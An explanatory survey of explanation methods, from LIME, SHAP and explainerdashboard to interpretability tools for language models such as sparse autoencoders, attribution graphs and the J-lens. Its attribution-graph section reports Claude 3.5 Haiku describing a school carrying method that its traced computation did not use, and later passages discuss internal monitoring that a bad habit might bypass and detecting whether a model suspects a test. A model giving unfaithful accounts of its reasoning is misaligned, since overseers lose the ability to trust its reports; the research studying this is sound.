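Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model bends sharply even near the case, there may be no faithful straight-line summary, though LIME can estimate how well its summary fits and show the user that figure. They also noted that the listed items can be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" is responding to the colour of the whole picture, which no selection of patches can express. LIME's bars are also uncertain because it samples at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this.

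LIME, which uses bars to show how much each word contributed to a prediction, can help people spot a flawed classifier even if the bars' exact lengths are unreliable. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the bars pointed to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same headers, so the problem didn't show up in the accuracy figure. But anyone who looked at the bars could see, without knowing any mathematics, that the classifier was likely to fail elsewhere.

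### SHAP shares out the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the input features, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and a base value. SHAP adds the input features one at a time, notes how much each moves the score when it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. The result for input feature *i* is its Shapley value:

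$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the full set of input features, *S* is a group of features already added, and *v(S)* is the model's score when only that group is known. The fraction is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the group *S* comes before feature *i*.

Two input features have only two orders. If income arrives first, the score goes from 0.30 to 0.50, a rise of 0.20, and the loan then takes it to 0.60, a rise of 0.10. If the loan arrives first, the score falls by 0.10 to 0.20, and income then lifts it by 0.40. The averages are

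$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \frac{0.20 + 0.40}{2} = 0.30, \qquad \phi_{\text{loan}} = \frac{-0.10 + 0.10}{2} = 0$$

The bars add up, since 0.30 + 0.30 + 0 is 0.60. But the loan's bar is empty, and the loan changed the score in both orders. An applicant who read this chart would naturally conclude that the loan made no difference. Without the loan, she would have scored 0.50 and the bank would have turned her down.

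The calculation is correct, because a Shapley value is an average, and here the average of a fall and an equal rise is zero. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form with certain desirable properties, including that the bars always sum to the prediction. This is an advantage over LIME, whose bars miss the prediction by 0.01 in this example. These properties don't prevent the empty bar, because any method that gives each input feature a single number has no separate number for the joint effect of income and loan and has to include it elsewhere.

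Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitting routine returns Shapley values if one changes the weights. In the loan example, this means making the fit exact for the reference applicant and the real one, and weighting the two cases in between equally. LIME's original weights were a sensible guess, but they generally do not give Shapley values.

Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of input features grows. Thirty features have more than a billion combinations, so SHAP software samples them or uses shortcuts that work only for certain kinds of model, such as collections of decision trees.

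### What stands in for a missing input feature

Most models cannot run with income left blank. To find the score "without" income, the software must put something in its place, and the bars depend on what it puts there.

The loan example used a fixed reference applicant. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls the results baseline Shapley values, and they can depend on arbitrary choices about how the data is coded. In a model that is a plain weighted sum, each bar is the weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the reference value. If women are coded as 0 and men as 1, and the reference is zero, the bar for sex is empty for every woman. If the codes are swapped, it is empty for every man instead. Using the average as the reference removes this particular problem.

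Another option is to fill the gap with values from a set of background cases and average the results. Suppose the four kinds of applicant in the table are equally common in the bank's data. The base value is then 0.40, and the same applicant gets 0.175 for income and 0.025 for the loan. Her score is still 0.60 and the model hasn't changed, but the loan now has a small positive bar.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight definitions that differ in just this respect. Some of the main ones are:

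| Stand-in for the missing value | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | A chosen reference value | Very sensitive to the choice |
| Marginal | Other cases, whoever they are | Ignores links with the values already known |
| Conditional | Only cases that match the values already known | Hard to estimate with many input features |
| Filtered | Only cases with a chosen outcome, such as approval | Mixes attribution with a comparison to that group |

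The choice between marginal and conditional stand-ins has caused the longest argument. Suppose a model uses only income, scoring high earners 0.60 and everyone else 0.20. Half the applicants live in a wealthy postcode, where 90% are high earners, and half live elsewhere, where 10% are. For a high earner from the wealthy postcode, marginal stand-ins give income the whole 0.20 above the average score of 0.40 and give postcode nothing. With conditional stand-ins, postcode gets 0.08 and income 0.12, even though the model never reads the postcode, because knowing the postcode alone raises the expected score to 0.56.

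That would be an error for someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden input feature, but someone who wants to know which facts about a person go along with a high score might prefer it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither approach is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the attributions should follow the model or the patterns in the data. Both also have practical drawbacks. With marginal stand-ins, the software tests people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Conditional stand-ins need enough similar cases to average over, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that they can give counterintuitive attributions when data are sparse.

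Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then suggested assuming that input features are independent to simplify the calculation. When the features are not independent, the simplified calculation, which uses marginal averages, gives different bars from the original definition, and a chart of either can be labeled "SHAP".

### Heat maps and integrated gradients

For images, each pixel is an input feature, and a heat map colours the pixels by their attributions. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. Software for training networks already computes gradients, so making the map takes little extra work.

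A gradient measures only how the model's output responds to small changes in the image, and that response may be zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, yet the input is plainly responsible for the output, which would be 0 if the input were 0.

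Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline such as an all-black image and brightens it gradually into the real one, adding up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *x′* is the baseline and *α* runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (the real image). In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of ½ by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. The attributions for all pixels sum to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. In practice, the method needs about 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Calculating exact Shapley values for an image of 100 by 100 pixels would require going through every possible order of 10,000 pixels.

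Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy a sum rule, but they can divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. On the straight path from baseline to input, the first number is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each number half, because whichever number is changed from its baseline second raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right. They also claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its type with certain properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others later found counterexamples to the original claims,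 and they supply new conditions that do single it out.

With a black baseline, the formula gives a black pixel zero attribution, however much the model depends on it, because the pixel doesn't differ from the baseline and the first bracket is zero. The map can thus leave a dark patch on a scan uncoloured even when that patch drives the diagnosis. Even accurate colouring shows a doctor only which location mattered, not whether the shape, texture or brightness of the tissue there made the difference.

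Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such disagreements to choices that charts rarely show, including the stand-in for missing values, the reference point, the path from one to the other, and the neighbourhood that counts as local. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and offer a ten-item checklist for researchers to report alongside any heat map or ranking. Even naming the reference applicant on a bar chart would make it much easier to read.

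### Partial dependence curves

A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes as one input feature varies. The software takes a sample of people, sets that feature to the same value for all of them, leaves their other features unchanged, and averages the model's outputs. It then repeats this with the next value.

$$\text{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(v,\ \text{everything else about person } k\bigr)$$

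If half the bank's applicants have high incomes, the average score is (0.30 + 0.50)/2 = 0.40 without a loan and (0.20 + 0.60)/2 = 0.40 with one. The curve is flat because the loan's opposite effects on the score cancel across people, as they did earlier across orders.

Many versions of the plot also draw a thin line for each person behind the thick average line. Here, the ordinary earners' lines would slope down from 0.30 to 0.20, and the high earners' lines would slope up from 0.50 to 0.60. A reader who looks only at the average line will miss these opposite trends.

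Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) point out in *Gamut* that partial dependence assumes the input features are uncorrelated. They contrast its plots with the curves of a generalised additive model, a type of glassbox model that adds up one curve for each input feature. The two charts look alike, but nobody can rebuild a complicated model from its partial dependence plots. The additive model's curves are the model itself, so a person could compute any of its predictions by reading a value off each curve and adding the values up.

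### Counterfactuals

A refused applicant may care less about bars than about what would have to be different. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that flips the decision. The software searches for an altered applicant *x′* as close as possible to the real one *x* whose score crosses the line:

$$\text{minimise} \ D(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \geq 0.55$$

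For an applicant with an ordinary income and an existing loan, who scores 0.20, the smallest change that leads to approval is a high income. An applicant with an ordinary income and no loan needs both a high income and a loan, since a high income alone brings the score only to 0.50. For a refused applicant with a high income and no debt, the smallest change is to take out another loan first.

That last answer describes the model accurately but is terrible financial advice. It might still be the most useful result any of these tools could produce here, because a bank that saw it would want to know why its model rewards borrowing. The search can also find changes that turn an approval into a rejection. For the approved applicant whose loan has an empty bar in the Shapley chart, removing the loan alone lowers her score to 0.50 and flips the decision.

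Counterfactuals also depend on a hidden choice, which is how to measure the distance *D*. To find the "smallest" change, someone must decide whether an extra £5,000 of income is a bigger or smaller change than paying off a credit card, and a different weighting may change the answer. Some of the changes a counterfactual might propose are impossible, such as becoming younger. A single counterfactual also gives only one point where the decision flips, so the applicant learns little about what happens a short distance away in another direction.

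### explainerdashboard, screen by screen

Oege Dijk announced explainerdashboard, a free Python package, in October 2020. It needs only a couple of lines of code to turn a trained model and a table of test cases into an interactive website. Dijk argued that "the old black-box trope" was out of date because SHAP and LIME had made it easy to calculate what each input feature had added to a prediction. But this was straightforward only for data scientists, and managers, supervisors and regulators needed to be able to see it for themselves.

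The project's own description, reproduced by the software index ecosyste.ms, adds two audiences: customers who ask why they received a prediction, and staff who work with a model every day and need a sense of when it "is likely missing information and may have to be overruled". These aims are sensible, and a caseworker with this website is much better off than one with only a score.

The package is still used and maintained. The release notes for version 0.5.2, dated 25 January (explainerdashboard, 2026), list fixes for newer versions of the charting and modelling software it relies on. One fix was for XGBoost, a popular program for building models from decision trees, which had begun to store its starting score in a format that the SHAP code could not reliably read. The package had reached version 0.5.8 by 9 February, according to Anaconda's *explainerdashboard* page.

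According to explainerdashboard's *ExplainerTabs*, the standard website has seven screens. The first ranks the input features by importance. The viewer can choose to measure importance by the average size of each feature's SHAP values or by permutation importance, which is how much worse the model performs when the software shuffles that feature's column in the data. Neither measure has a sign, so the viewer can't tell whether a high-ranking feature raises scores, lowers them, or does both.

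The performance screen for a yes-or-no model shows how many answers were right and wrong at a chosen cut-off and plots how well the scores separate the two groups. It contains no explanations. It is arguably the most trustworthy of the seven screens because it compares predictions with what happened, but its results are reliable only for people like those in the test data.

A third screen covers individual predictions. The viewer picks a person and sees the score, a chart and table of SHAP contributions, and a partial dependence plot. The loan applicant would see her nearly empty bar here, but not what replaced the missing values. According to explainerdashboard's *Explainers*, the package guesses which type of SHAP calculation suits the model. If the calculation needs background cases and the developer supplies none, the package uses the test cases and warns the developer, but not the applicant.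 In a trial by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, charts of this kind made fraud analysts more confident but not more accurate.

An input's Shapley value also depends on the units of the model's output. The package shows probabilities by default because they are easier for non-specialists, but a developer can switch to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that an event happens to the chance that it doesn't. In log-odds, the four loan scores are −0.85 for the baseline, 0 for income alone, −1.39 for loan alone and 0.41 for both. With the reference applicant as baseline, the loan's Shapley value is then (−0.54 + 0.41)/2, or about −0.07, whereas in probabilities it was zero.

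The "what if" screen lets the viewer edit a person's details and watch the score and the bars change. Deleting the loan would show the score drop from 0.60 to 0.50. This is the best screen for catching a misleading bar, but the viewer has to suspect something already, because the screen doesn't search for the change that flips the decision. It also accepts combinations of details that no real person could have, and the model's score for those means very little.

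The next screen plots one dot per person, with the value of an input feature on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If the background data contain the four kinds of applicant in equal numbers, the dots for people with loans sit at +0.025 and −0.025. They look like noise until the viewer colours them by income, which makes the pattern obvious. A viewer has only one colouring to try when the model has two input features, but 39 for every plot when it has forty.

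The interactions screen is meant to solve this problem by splitting each SHAP value into a direct effect and the effects that an input feature has jointly with others. With the reference applicant as baseline, the loan's SHAP value of zero splits into a direct effect of −0.10 and a joint effect with income of +0.10. However, this is the screen most likely to be missing. According to explainerdashboard, it can take a long time to compute, and the package leaves it out when the model or the output units don't support it. The SHAP code can't calculate interactions in probabilities, the default units, for several of the most popular tree-based models.

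The seventh screen works only for models made of decision trees. It shows the tests each tree applied to a person's data and the results that led to its prediction, so the viewer sees the model's own steps rather than a post-hoc explanation. The project's example is a forest of 50 trees, each up to five tests deep. Any one tree is easy to follow, but the model's prediction averages all 50, and reading up to 250 test results does little to help the viewer understand it.

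The person who builds the dashboard also decides how much of this anyone else sees. A one-page version drops the "what if", interactions and tree screens. explainerdashboard's *ExplainerComponents* presents developers' control over which interactive parts users can adjust as a benefit. A limited version is good design for a busy caseworker, but a regulator would do well to ask for the full set of screens and controls.

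Dijk was right about how easy the calculation had become. But people called models black boxes because nobody could say why a model reached its result, and a full set of contributions doesn't explain that. The loan applicant's bars are misleading about the loan even though they are complete and correct by their own definition.

### What a global ranking averages away

The ranking on the opening screen is often the only chart that reaches a manager. To make it, the software drops the signs from everyone's attributions and averages them for each input feature. In the loan model with equal numbers of each kind of applicant, income averages 0.15 and the loan 0.025, a ratio of six to one. Yet the loan shifts every applicant's score by 0.10, while income shifts it by 0.20 or 0.40.

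Averaging also hides input features that matter a lot for a few people. Suppose one feature contributes 0.30 to the prediction for ten out of a hundred applicants and nothing for the rest, while another contributes 0.04 for everyone. Their averages are 0.03 and 0.04, so the second feature ranks higher, even though the first may have changed the outcome in ten cases and the second in none.

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) found the same thing in a model trained on 1994 American census records to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by the average size of its attributions, at 0.73, but was among the top three input features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower average, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by average but second by range, the gap between its highest and lowest attributions,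 because a few people had extreme losses.

These rankings measure different things, and none is the correct one. Okeson and colleagues suggest showing several side by side, although comparing four charts takes longer than reading one. The extra charts can also expose faults in the data. One developer in their study, looking at a health model, found through an alternative ranking a group of patients with diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly realistic and probably meant missing or mistyped values. All ten developers they had interviewed beforehand used the standard averaged ranking somewhere in their work, and knew that the average could be a problem.

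Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed a different way to get an overall view of a model. Their SP-LIME method picks a small set of cases whose explanations together cover the important input features with little repetition, and shows them one by one. This gives the reader more to look at, but each explanation still describes an individual case.

### Other dashboards

Google's What-If Tool emphasizes experimentation. Hohman and colleagues describe it as combining partial dependence plots with tools for inspecting and editing single cases. It can also find the most similar real case in the data that received the opposite prediction. Using a real case avoids comparisons with impossible people, but the nearest real person may differ in many ways, and the viewer then has to work out which differences mattered.

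InterpretML, an open-source package from Microsoft, offers SHAP, LIME and partial dependence for complicated models, but its main attraction is that it can also train an additive glassbox model and display that model's own curves. A bank using it for the loan model would need to allow a joint term for income and loan, because an additive model with only one curve for each could not reproduce the four scores. The joint effect would then have its own chart, so readers could at least see it. InterpretML also offers the averaged ranking, which has the same problems here.

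Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard starts by looking for groups of cases in which the model is wrong unusually often. The user can then compare these groups and examine attributions and counterfactuals within them. For someone worried about a particular group of people, this is a better starting point than a global ranking, but finding where a model fails does not fully explain why it fails.

In *RIXA*, Becker, Schwall and colleagues reviewed several other dashboards, including modelStudio, OmniXAI and Google's Explainable AI, and judged that they mainly serve people who build models. Their own prototype adds a chatbot to the charts so that users can ask for explanations in ordinary language. They acknowledge that language models can make things up, and try to base the chatbot's answers on calculated results.

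In their demonstration, a user asks about the risk factors for heart disease. The system runs SHAP on a model that predicts heart disease and describes the features with the largest values. But SHAP measures what moves the model's score, and the user asked what causes the disease. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions describe causes in the world only under assumptions that people rarely state and that seldom hold. A careful reader has some chance of noticing the difference in a bar chart with "SHAP" on the axis, but much less in a fluent paragraph.

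## Tools that describe the inside of a language model

One set of bars can cover a loan model's output because it is a single number. A language model returns one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including the tokens the model has just written. If a chatbot writes a 300-token answer to a 200-token question, a tool that scores how much every earlier token contributed to each token of the answer will produce 104,850 scores. More than two-fifths of them measure the contribution of tokens in the answer itself, which is the text the reader wanted explained.

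Short answers pose a different problem, because scores on the input words can't show an intermediate step that isn't in the prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The scores would presumably be highest for "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and a reader would learn almost nothing from them. The model may have first worked out that the state is Texas, or it may have repeated a sentence from its training data. To find out which, researchers have to look at the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token on the way to an answer.

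### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in one of those lists, *x*, and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a long inventory. Each item is a learned feature with its own direction *d*, an arrow of length 1, and the SAE's output is a strength *f* for every item. Engineers train it to minimise

$$\Bigl\lVert x - \sum_i f_i\,d_i \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0$$

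The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the total strength and so pushes most strengths to zero. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the learned features should represent. A learned feature is active when its strength is above zero.

The network with two neurons and arrows for cat, car and tree shows what this objective leaves out. Suppose an SAE has found the three arrows and λ is 0.1. A cat alone puts the network at (1, 0), but the strength for "cat" that minimizes the objective is 0.95, because the last 0.05 would add more penalty than it removed in error. If a cat is faintly present, at strength 0.04, the minimizing strength is zero and the explanation omits the cat. (Newer SAEs use other penalties or cut-offs that reduce this shrinkage.) The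 reconstruction also misses anything that doesn't fit an item in the inventory.

The penalty can even lead an SAE to represent two concepts as one. A cat and a car together put the network's activation at (0.5, 0.87). Describing that point with two arrows takes a total strength of two, but a fourth learned feature pointing straight at it would need a strength of only one. If cats and cars often appear together, training may therefore produce a "cat with car" feature, whether or not the network treats the pair as a unit. The reconstruction error would still be very low, because it measures only how much of the activation the SAE fails to recover, and an SAE can recover nearly all of it with features that the original model doesn't use.

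The explanation therefore relies on a second trained network from the first step. Cammarata's argument about neurons is partly an argument for doing without that network.

### Labels that one model writes and another tests

Training an SAE often produces more than a hundred thousand learned features, identified by number. People can't label that many by hand, so researchers use a language model. It reads the passages in which a feature was most active and writes a short description of the feature. Another model then receives the description, without the activity, and predicts where the feature will be active in new text. Researchers score the description by how well these predictions match the feature's actual activity. OpenAI's 2023 study of neurons used this method and measured the match by correlation.

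Some newer scores ask for less. In one from the research group EleutherAI, which Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, includes among its methods, a judge model sees passages with certain tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens should activate the learned feature:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active cases the judge accepts}}{\text{all active cases}} + \frac{\text{inactive cases the judge rejects}}{\text{all inactive cases}}\right)$$

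A judge that accepts everything scores 0.5. A label that is too broad can still score close to 1, because the inactive cases have random tokens highlighted. This contrast is as easy as the one with random text that Tigges and colleagues used.

The model that writes the labels sometimes fails obviously. One labelling method on Neuronpedia shows the model 24 tokens around a learned feature's strongest activation, plus the ten words that the feature promotes most. For one feature in Gemma 3, the published label consists of the model's working notes, which contain a copy of the lists it received ("locked, locked, locked, locked") and a plan to look for commonalities. A fluent but wrong label is more dangerous because it looks like a correct one.

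### One page on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia was the creation of Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, and its search covers more than 50 million learned features and other directions in open models. Each has its own dashboard. Number 20156 in layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model, happens to concern dashboards. The SAE that produced it has 131,072 learned features, and Neuronpedia gives these details:

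| Part of the page | Content for number 20156 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| First label | "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" | Written by GPT-4o-mini |
| Second label | "dashboard" | Written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Words promoted | "Dashboard" (2.17), "dashboards" (1.60), "DASH" (1.23) | Calculated from weights |
| Words suppressed | "wine" (−0.32), "Bitter" (−0.28) | Calculated from weights |
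| Share of tokens on which it is active | 0.003% | Counted over 24,576 passages of 128 tokens |

That share is roughly a hundred tokens out of three million. The two labels differ on whether code matters, and a passage about a car's dashboard would be a good test. According to Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, visitors can read the passages that activated a learned feature most strongly, or type in their own text and see where it activates the feature. They can also vote on labels and write better ones.

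Some labels have a score of up to 100, and clicking the score opens the details of the test. Many labels have no score. For example, Neuronpedia shows "No Scores" for a learned feature in Gemma 3 that a model labelled "for and let loops with j", but the label looks just as authoritative as one with a score.

The promoted words are a useful check on the labels because no language model writes them. According to EleutherAI, the software computes them by multiplying the learned feature's direction by the table the model uses to turn its final activity into scores for words. For number 20156, they agree with the labels. For another learned feature on Neuronpedia, a model wrote the label "dashboard development. managed dashboard projects", but the promoted words include "VIDED" and "Resolved". The label might still be right about what activates the feature, since a learned feature can respond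 to one thing and promote another, like the neuron that fires on a password-cracking tool and promotes "John". But someone who used the label to predict the model's next words would do badly.

Steering is the most direct test available for a learned feature. The user adds the feature's direction to the model's activations at a chosen strength and compares the answers with and without it. If adding the "dashboard" direction makes the model mention dashboards unprompted, the direction has the expected effect when added artificially. It is harder to establish whether the model uses that direction in ordinary operation.

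In November 2026, Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced pages for 8.6 million ordinary neurons from nine models, so visitors can now also browse neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### Attribution graphs and the sum 36 + 59

A page about "Texas" would show when that learned feature is active, but not whether the model used it to produce the answer "Austin". To find that out, researchers need to see how the features connect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to draw these connections as an attribution graph, a diagram of the learned features that led from a prompt to one token of the model's output.

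First the researchers build a replacement model. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to reproduce the output of each layer's neurons using learned features instead. Unlike an SAE, which describes activity at one point, a transcoder replaces a calculation, so researchers can trace influence through it. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million learned features.

For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement picked the same next token as the original on only 50% of a set of fairly hard prompts, which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add "error nodes" that contain whatever the replacement got wrong. They also copy over the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. These changes force the outputs to match exactly, but they don't explain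 the errors. If the replacement computes 90 where the original computes 95, an error node adds the missing 5 without showing how the original produced it.

Next comes the tracing. The influence of one learned feature *s* on a later one *t* is its activity multiplied by the weight that connects them:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

Suppose "Texas" has activity 4 and "say a capital" has activity 3, and their weights into "say Austin" are 0.5 and 1. They contribute 2 and 3, so "say Austin" receives a total of 5. Even a short prompt can have millions of such connections. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but it still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. People then label the learned features and group them by hand, so the tidy diagrams in the published papers partly reflect human judgment.

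Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers test it on the original model. In the Dallas case, the graph contained a route through Texas and a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" group of learned features and switched on "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The original model then answered "Sacramento", which it should not have done if it had only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

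The best-known result concerns addition. Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs 95 when given 36 + 59, and the graph shows parallel paths to that answer. One path is approximate. Learned features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed into a feature for sums near 92. Another path is exact but covers only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together, these paths give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

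Then the researchers asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same paths as before, with no sign of carrying. The model's explanation is highly plausible, since it describes the method taught in school textbooks, but it is unfaithful. Nothing in training requires a model's explanation to match its calculation. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learns to do arithmetic through whatever weights reduce its error.

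Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by interfering with them. When they suppressed the learned features for "ends in 6", the approximate path stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. The same reasoning predicts 92 when "ends in 9" is suppressed, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading too much into such numbers. The more important claim, that the two paths are separate, held up in both directions.

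Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. Even in those, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They also don't explain attention. They can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model moved it. When a graph is good, a trained reader can see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two. That is fast for research, but a bank could not do it for every refused applicant, and for about three prompts in four it might not find a satisfying explanation.

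Outsiders can now draw these graphs for open models with Circuit-tracer, a tool by Hanna and Piotrowski of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Since June 2025 it has run on Neuronpedia, where users type a prompt and get an interactive graph. In April 2026 the site added circuit tracing that covers attention, from a team at Fudan University. A graph from the website is still a hypothesis about the original model until someone runs the suppression and swapping tests.

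### The J-lens

Neuronpedia produces the promoted-words list on a page by multiplying a direction from layer 9 by a table meant for the last layer, ignoring the layers in between. Researchers often apply the same shortcut to a whole activation and call it the logit lens. It works well in a model's late layers but badly in its early ones.

The J-lens (short for Jacobian lens), which Shone and Dunlap used to put neurons' outputs into words, corrects for the missing layers. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a tiny change in the residual stream *h* at one token alters the final layer, at that token and at later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

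$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here *W*<sub>U</sub> is the model's own word table, "norm" rescales the result, and softmax turns scores into shares that add up to 1. The lens takes one activation and returns a ranked list of tokens that such an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

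The J-lens uses the same gradient that colours a heat map, but averages it over many unrelated texts instead of taking it from a single case. Averaging picks out directions that stand for a word in general and discards effects specific to one prompt. Suppose a direction raises the score for "eight" by 2 in one prompt about spiders and has no effect in 999 others. Its average effect is only 0.002, so "eight" drops out of the result. A direction that raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in every prompt still has an average effect of 0.5.

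The lists can include steps that the model doesn't write down. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. The model copied the sentence and wrote no numbers, but partway through the word "crookedly", the top tokens went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones.

They also tested the lens by swapping one concept's direction for another's. When they asked the model to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared near the top of the list. They swapped its direction for that of "Rugby", and the model gave rugby as the sport it had thought of. Across many categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They repeated the test with concept directions obtained in another way, splitting each into a part that lens directions could express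 and a remainder. The lens part held only 6 or 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

The lens finds directions by their effect on output, so a sceptic could object that pushing on them was bound to change the output. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, finds the experiments on reasoning steps the model doesn't write out more convincing. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model should first identify France. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate country changed answers more effectively than swapping the final city, which is hard to explain if "France" is just an imprecise version of "Paris". The reviewer's team reproduced much of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, although the two swaps worked about equally well on some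 prompts in that model.

The J-lens depends less on a second opaque model than any other tool here. It doesn't require training a new network, and the reviewer's team got good results from only 25 prompts. The lens can only show concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection", a trick for smuggling instructions into a model's input, shows up as "prompt" and "injection" separately. It also doesn't show how concepts relate, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" in a list has to infer the connection. The output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

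A more serious limitation for anyone looking for problems is that routine processing, such as keeping grammar straight, largely bypasses the directions the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues say that a bad habit might bypass them too if training had reinforced it enough. An alarming word on the list is therefore a reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The review similarly rates the lens as clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them. The lens's usefulness may also depend on the model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that on that small, old model, the lens did worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token.

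### Models that put activations into words

SAEs, graphs and lenses give the reader separate pieces of information to put together. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that SAEs and graphs "don't speak for themselves". A tool that described the model's internals in a sentence would be far more convenient.

A language model can describe its own workings, but its descriptions may be wrong. For example, it may say it carried the 1 when adding two numbers, even if it computed the sum another way. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) notes that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from invention. Lindsey therefore inserted a known concept into models' activations and asked whether they noticed anything. The models sometimes detected the concept and named it correctly. An explanation tool needs to be more reliable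 than this, so other researchers have trained models specifically for the task.

An activation oracle takes a model's activations and a question, such as whether the user is a doctor, and returns an answer. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on questions about activations, on yes-or-no classification tasks, and on predicting the text around an activation. They wanted it to handle questions very unlike those in training. It is hard to know what a correct answer proves, because an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from the text, as any chatbot would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason the tools are hard to evaluate. If someone asked whether a model suspects a test, an oracle that worked this way would answer based on how it interprets the prompt rather than on what the model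 represented.

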